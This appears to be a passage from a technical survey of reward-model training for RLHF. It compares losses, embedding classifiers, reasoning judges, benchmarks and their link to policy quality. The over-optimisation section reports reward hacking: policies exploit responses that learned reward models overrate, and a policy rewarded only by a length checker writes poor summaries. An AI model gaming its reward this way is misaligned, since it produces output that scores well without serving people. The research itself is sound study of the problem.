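| Wang, Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.000002 | 256 | 1 |
| *CRISP* | Qwen3-4B, all weights trained | 0.00001 | 32 | 2 |
| *CRISP* | Qwen3-0.6B, all weights trained | 0.00002 | 32 | 2 |
| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning* | Small model with adapters | 0.00001 | 16 per device | 2 |
| *OR Else* | Llama-3.2-1B, frozen | 0.0002 | 8 | 3 |

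*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains the scoring layer together with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the language model. It limits training to two epochs to make the reward model less likely to learn brittle patterns.

*OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy training, freezes the language model and trains only a small network on top of it, with one hidden layer of 512 units and about a million weights. The learning rate is a hundred times that of Nemotron-Cascade and close to the aircraft baseline's 0.0003. Training runs for three epochs over 8,000 pairs, or 3,000 gradient steps. Training on top of a frozen language model is much like fitting a control network to ready-made features, and the settings are similar.

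### Ratings against comparisons

A reward model can also learn to predict people's ratings of individual responses, instead of learning from comparisons. The two methods are hard to compare using separate datasets, because the prompts and annotators differ. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of label for the same responses. Annotators rated every response on five qualities, including helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

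The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair. They discarded pairs on which even those three disagreed widely or averaged out to no preference, which left 6,766 pairs for training. They fitted every reward model to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression models minimised the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The pairwise models used the Bradley–Terry loss, either in its plain form or in one of two versions that include the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3. With $\Delta$ for the winner's score minus the loser's, these are

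$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \ell_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

For a strong preference ($m = 3$) and a gap of 0.8, the margin loss and the scaled loss pull the scores apart with almost the same strength, 0.90 and 0.93. At a gap of 4, the pull from the margin loss is still 0.27, because the gap exceeds the margin by only 1, while the pull from the scaled loss has dropped to 0.05. The scaled loss makes strong preferences count more without requiring a gap of any particular size.

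| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |
| Judge that writes a comparison, then names the winner | 88.1 |
| Judge that only names the winner | 90.0 |

RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so chance could shift a score by about half a point. The 0.3-point gap between regression and the scaled loss is therefore weak evidence that either is better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters less than whether the loss uses all the information the annotators provided. The plain loss ignores how strong each preference was.

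Combining the two methods worked best, probably because ratings and comparisons contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still had a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Extrapolating from the regression model's weights through the combined model's weights raised the score to 94.1.

A single score is easier to interpret when it comes from a regression model than from a Bradley–Terry model. Regression predictions usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful". The best Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the test responses, and they are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

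The margin loss has not become standard. Meta used it for Llama 2, but Lambert reports that the company dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had diminished with scale.

### Classifiers on text embeddings

An approach that takes less computation leaves the language model frozen and uses it only to turn each prompt and response into an *embedding*, a fixed list of numbers. A much smaller model then learns from the embeddings. Sun and colleagues compared three such models: a network with the Bradley–Terry loss and two classifiers that predict from a single response whether it won its comparison. One classifier was a network and the other was LightGBM, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Gradient-boosted trees like these are easy to use as classifiers because a classifier doesn't have to process responses in pairs.

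The researchers used a publicly available reward model in place of the human judge and set its error rates between 5% and 38%. To test each learned reward, they generated 500 responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest learned reward, and scored it with the public model.

The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley–Terry network. Their choices also worsened less as the error rate rose, and they remained better with 5,000 to 40,000 labels. The Bradley–Terry network did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Since human annotators often disagree more than that, this result challenges the usual loss. But the experiment compared small models on frozen embeddings, and it is unclear whether the result would hold if training also changed the language model, as in most of the recipes above.

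Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts, which improved the learned rewards, especially when the responses to any one prompt were similar in quality. Labels that only compare responses to the same prompt don't change if a constant is added to all the rewards for that prompt. Comparisons across prompts limit how much these constants can vary. The simulated judge could make such comparisons easily because it gives every response a score, but a person might struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a good poem.

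### Reward models that reason first

Reasoning before answering has improved language models at mathematics and code, so it might also help them judge. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, have the model write a short assessment of a response, which they call a thought, and then ask it whether the response is good. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes". Different thoughts lead to different probabilities, so the relevant quantity is the average over possible thoughts. With $p^+$ for the preferred response's average and $p^-$ for the other's, the probability of the observed preference is

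$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log p$ as the score. The gradient of its negative log-likelihood is

$$-\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\big(\nabla\log p^+ - \nabla\log p^-\big),$$

where the fraction is the same factor, one minus the probability of the observed choice, that scales every update of an ordinary reward model. During training, the program estimates both averages from four sampled thoughts per response. Suppose the four thoughts about the preferred response give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. Their average is 0.7, and if the other response averages 0.3, the update has a weight of 0.3. Within it, each thought counts in proportion to its probability, so a thought that led to 0.9 gets 32% of the weight and the one that led to 0.2 gets 7%. Training makes the more heavily weighted thoughts more likely. For the response that lost,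 it makes them less likely.

Earlier reasoning judges used a simpler signal. Their developers rewarded the model for picking the right winner, with a general reinforcement learning method called GRPO that compares several attempts at the same question. Feng and colleagues trained all these models on 14,000 to 20,000 pairs per task, with four base models of 3 to 8 billion weights. Averaged over the base models, the percentages of test pairs that each method ordered correctly were:

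| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 67.9 | 59.5 | 79.6 |
| GRPO, comparing two responses | 63.6 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| GRPO, scoring one response at a time | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization | 70.4 | 61.4 | 84.7 |

The new method beat the ordinary reward model in all twelve combinations of task and base model, most clearly in mathematics. The GRPO judges did worse than a reward model that writes no text, but they were at a disadvantage. Feng and colleagues gave none of the models preliminary training on example judgements, and many failures came from answers in the wrong format. RM-R1, a published judge that had received such training, still scored only 63%, 52% and 55% on the three tasks.

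In tests with one of the 3-billion-weight models, removing the factor $p^-/(p^+ + p^-)$ from the loss cut accuracy in mathematics from 81.6% to 62.1%. Giving thoughts to an ordinary reward model without training it to write them changed accuracy by at most about one point, which suggests that the improvement came from learning which thoughts lead to correct judgements. The method takes more computation, because an ordinary reward model reads a response once, while this one may first write up to 1,000 tokens.

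### Predicting a distribution of ratings

A single score can't show whether the reward model is unsure. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has the language model rate a response from 1 to 9 and reads off the probability that it gives to each digit, which requires no new layer. The probability that the chosen response wins is the probability that its rating is strictly higher:

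$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid y_c)\sum_{s' < s} p(s' \mid y_r).$$

Suppose the chosen response has an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of a 5, while the rejected response is equally likely to get a 5 or a 6. The chosen response gets the higher rating only when it gets a 7, so its probability of winning is 0.8. Ties count as failures, so training pushes the two rating distributions apart. After training, the average rating serves as the reward.

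Switching from this loss to the Bradley–Terry loss with the same 32-billion-parameter language model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. On a role-playing test, however, the new method scored 64.3, nearly the same as the 64.2 of a Bradley–Terry model with a margin. Adding labels that marked responses as good, normal or bad raised the new method's score to 65.4, so at least on that test, the labels helped more than the distribution did.

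The quality labels also make the probabilities more trustworthy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* measures the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 27 points for the untrained language model, 11 after training on preferences, and 5 with quality labels. The comparison does not include a Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't show whether the usual loss would have done worse.

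### How the benchmarks rank them

RewardBench became less useful as scores approached 100%. Malik and colleagues built a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, mostly new questions from real users, on which leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. A separate set of questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", tests whether the model scores every right answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer over the others.

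Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion weights and a single output, led the ranking that Malik and colleagues published, with a score of 84.1. LMUnit, which has 72 billion weights, scored 82.1, the highest among models that judge by generating text. General-purpose chatbots asked to act as judges scored lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. Gemini was much better than Skywork at mathematics (89.8 against 77.6) but worse at spotting off-topic answers. General models have improved greatly since 2025, so the order may have changed.

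The ranking also depends on the benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes DeepSeek's results for two models of the same size, one with a Bradley–Terry score and the other a judge that writes critiques:

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry, 27 billion weights | Written critiques, 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.9 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 |
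| PPE, correct answers | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because some of the test data had leaked into training sets. Without RewardBench, the averages are 64.3 and 64.5. One earlier Skywork model scored 93.8 on RewardBench but averaged only 57.8 on the other three tests. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that this model beat theirs by 11 to 19 points on sections where GPT-4 had decided the right answers, but by about 2 points or less where people had decided them. The Skywork model had probably learned from GPT-4's judgements.

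A high rank on a general benchmark may also be a poor guide to performance on a specialised task. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry model with half a billion weights to judge how well a tutor responds to a student's mistake. It agreed with human preferences on 74% of test pairs, more than larger general-purpose reward models did.

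### Whether a better score gives a better policy

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in use depends on how it is used. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick from 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) earlier found a similar relation for mathematics and code.

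In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a higher benchmark score did not reliably produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different model than the policy or been trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the training recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model.

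Other groups have also found benchmark scores unreliable for comparing the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among the best reward models, between RewardBench scores and the performance of the resulting policies. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that low-scoring reward models usually led to poor policies, but that the highest-scoring one did not necessarily lead to the best policy. Razin and colleagues showed that accuracy also does not measure how widely a reward model's scores vary across a policy's own responses, which affects how fast the policy learns.

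The training algorithm can matter more than any of these differences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used their best reward model to train the same chatbot with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. The chatbot's score on Arena-Hard, a test in which another language model judges answers to difficult questions, rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with PPO and to 85.0 with REINFORCE.

### Over-optimisation

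A policy that keeps maximising a learned reward eventually finds responses that the reward model overrates. From then on, the learned reward can keep rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model as the true judge, trained smaller ones on its labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The true reward gained was approximately

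$$d(\alpha - \beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-N}, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. Larger reward models and more labels generally gave better peaks.

For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, best-of-N peaks at a $d$ of 2.5. Picking the best of $N$ responses moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so reaching the peak would take about 1,400 responses per prompt. Few people generate that many. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit on how far it moves the policy, which may be one reason benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than they predict the performance of trained policies.

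This problem appeared in the recent Nemotron-Cascade experiments, in which Wang, Lee and colleagues trained their policies for about 800 steps without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point. Training often became unstable or collapsed on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, because the scores became misleading. The researchers therefore used only prompts from that training data. They also removed mathematics problems, because including them had lowered the score on a mathematics competition test by two points. Larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better, in line with the 2023 result.

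Even with these precautions, the policy got worse at following exact instructions, which the reward model did not measure well. The 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning rose from 70.0 to 90.1 on Arena-Hard but fell from 70.8 to 50.1 on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a conflict between the qualities people prefer and following such instructions strictly. The drop is more a gap in the reward than a late-stage exploit, but it would not have shown up in the policy's learned reward.

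Later training, including a stage in which a program automatically checked whether answers followed the instructions, raised the IFEval score to 90.2 and left the Arena-Hard score at 87.9. The program could not replace the reward model. When the researchers used it as the only reward in early experiments, the policy's answers became worse by human standards, because a badly written summary still received the full reward if it was short enough.
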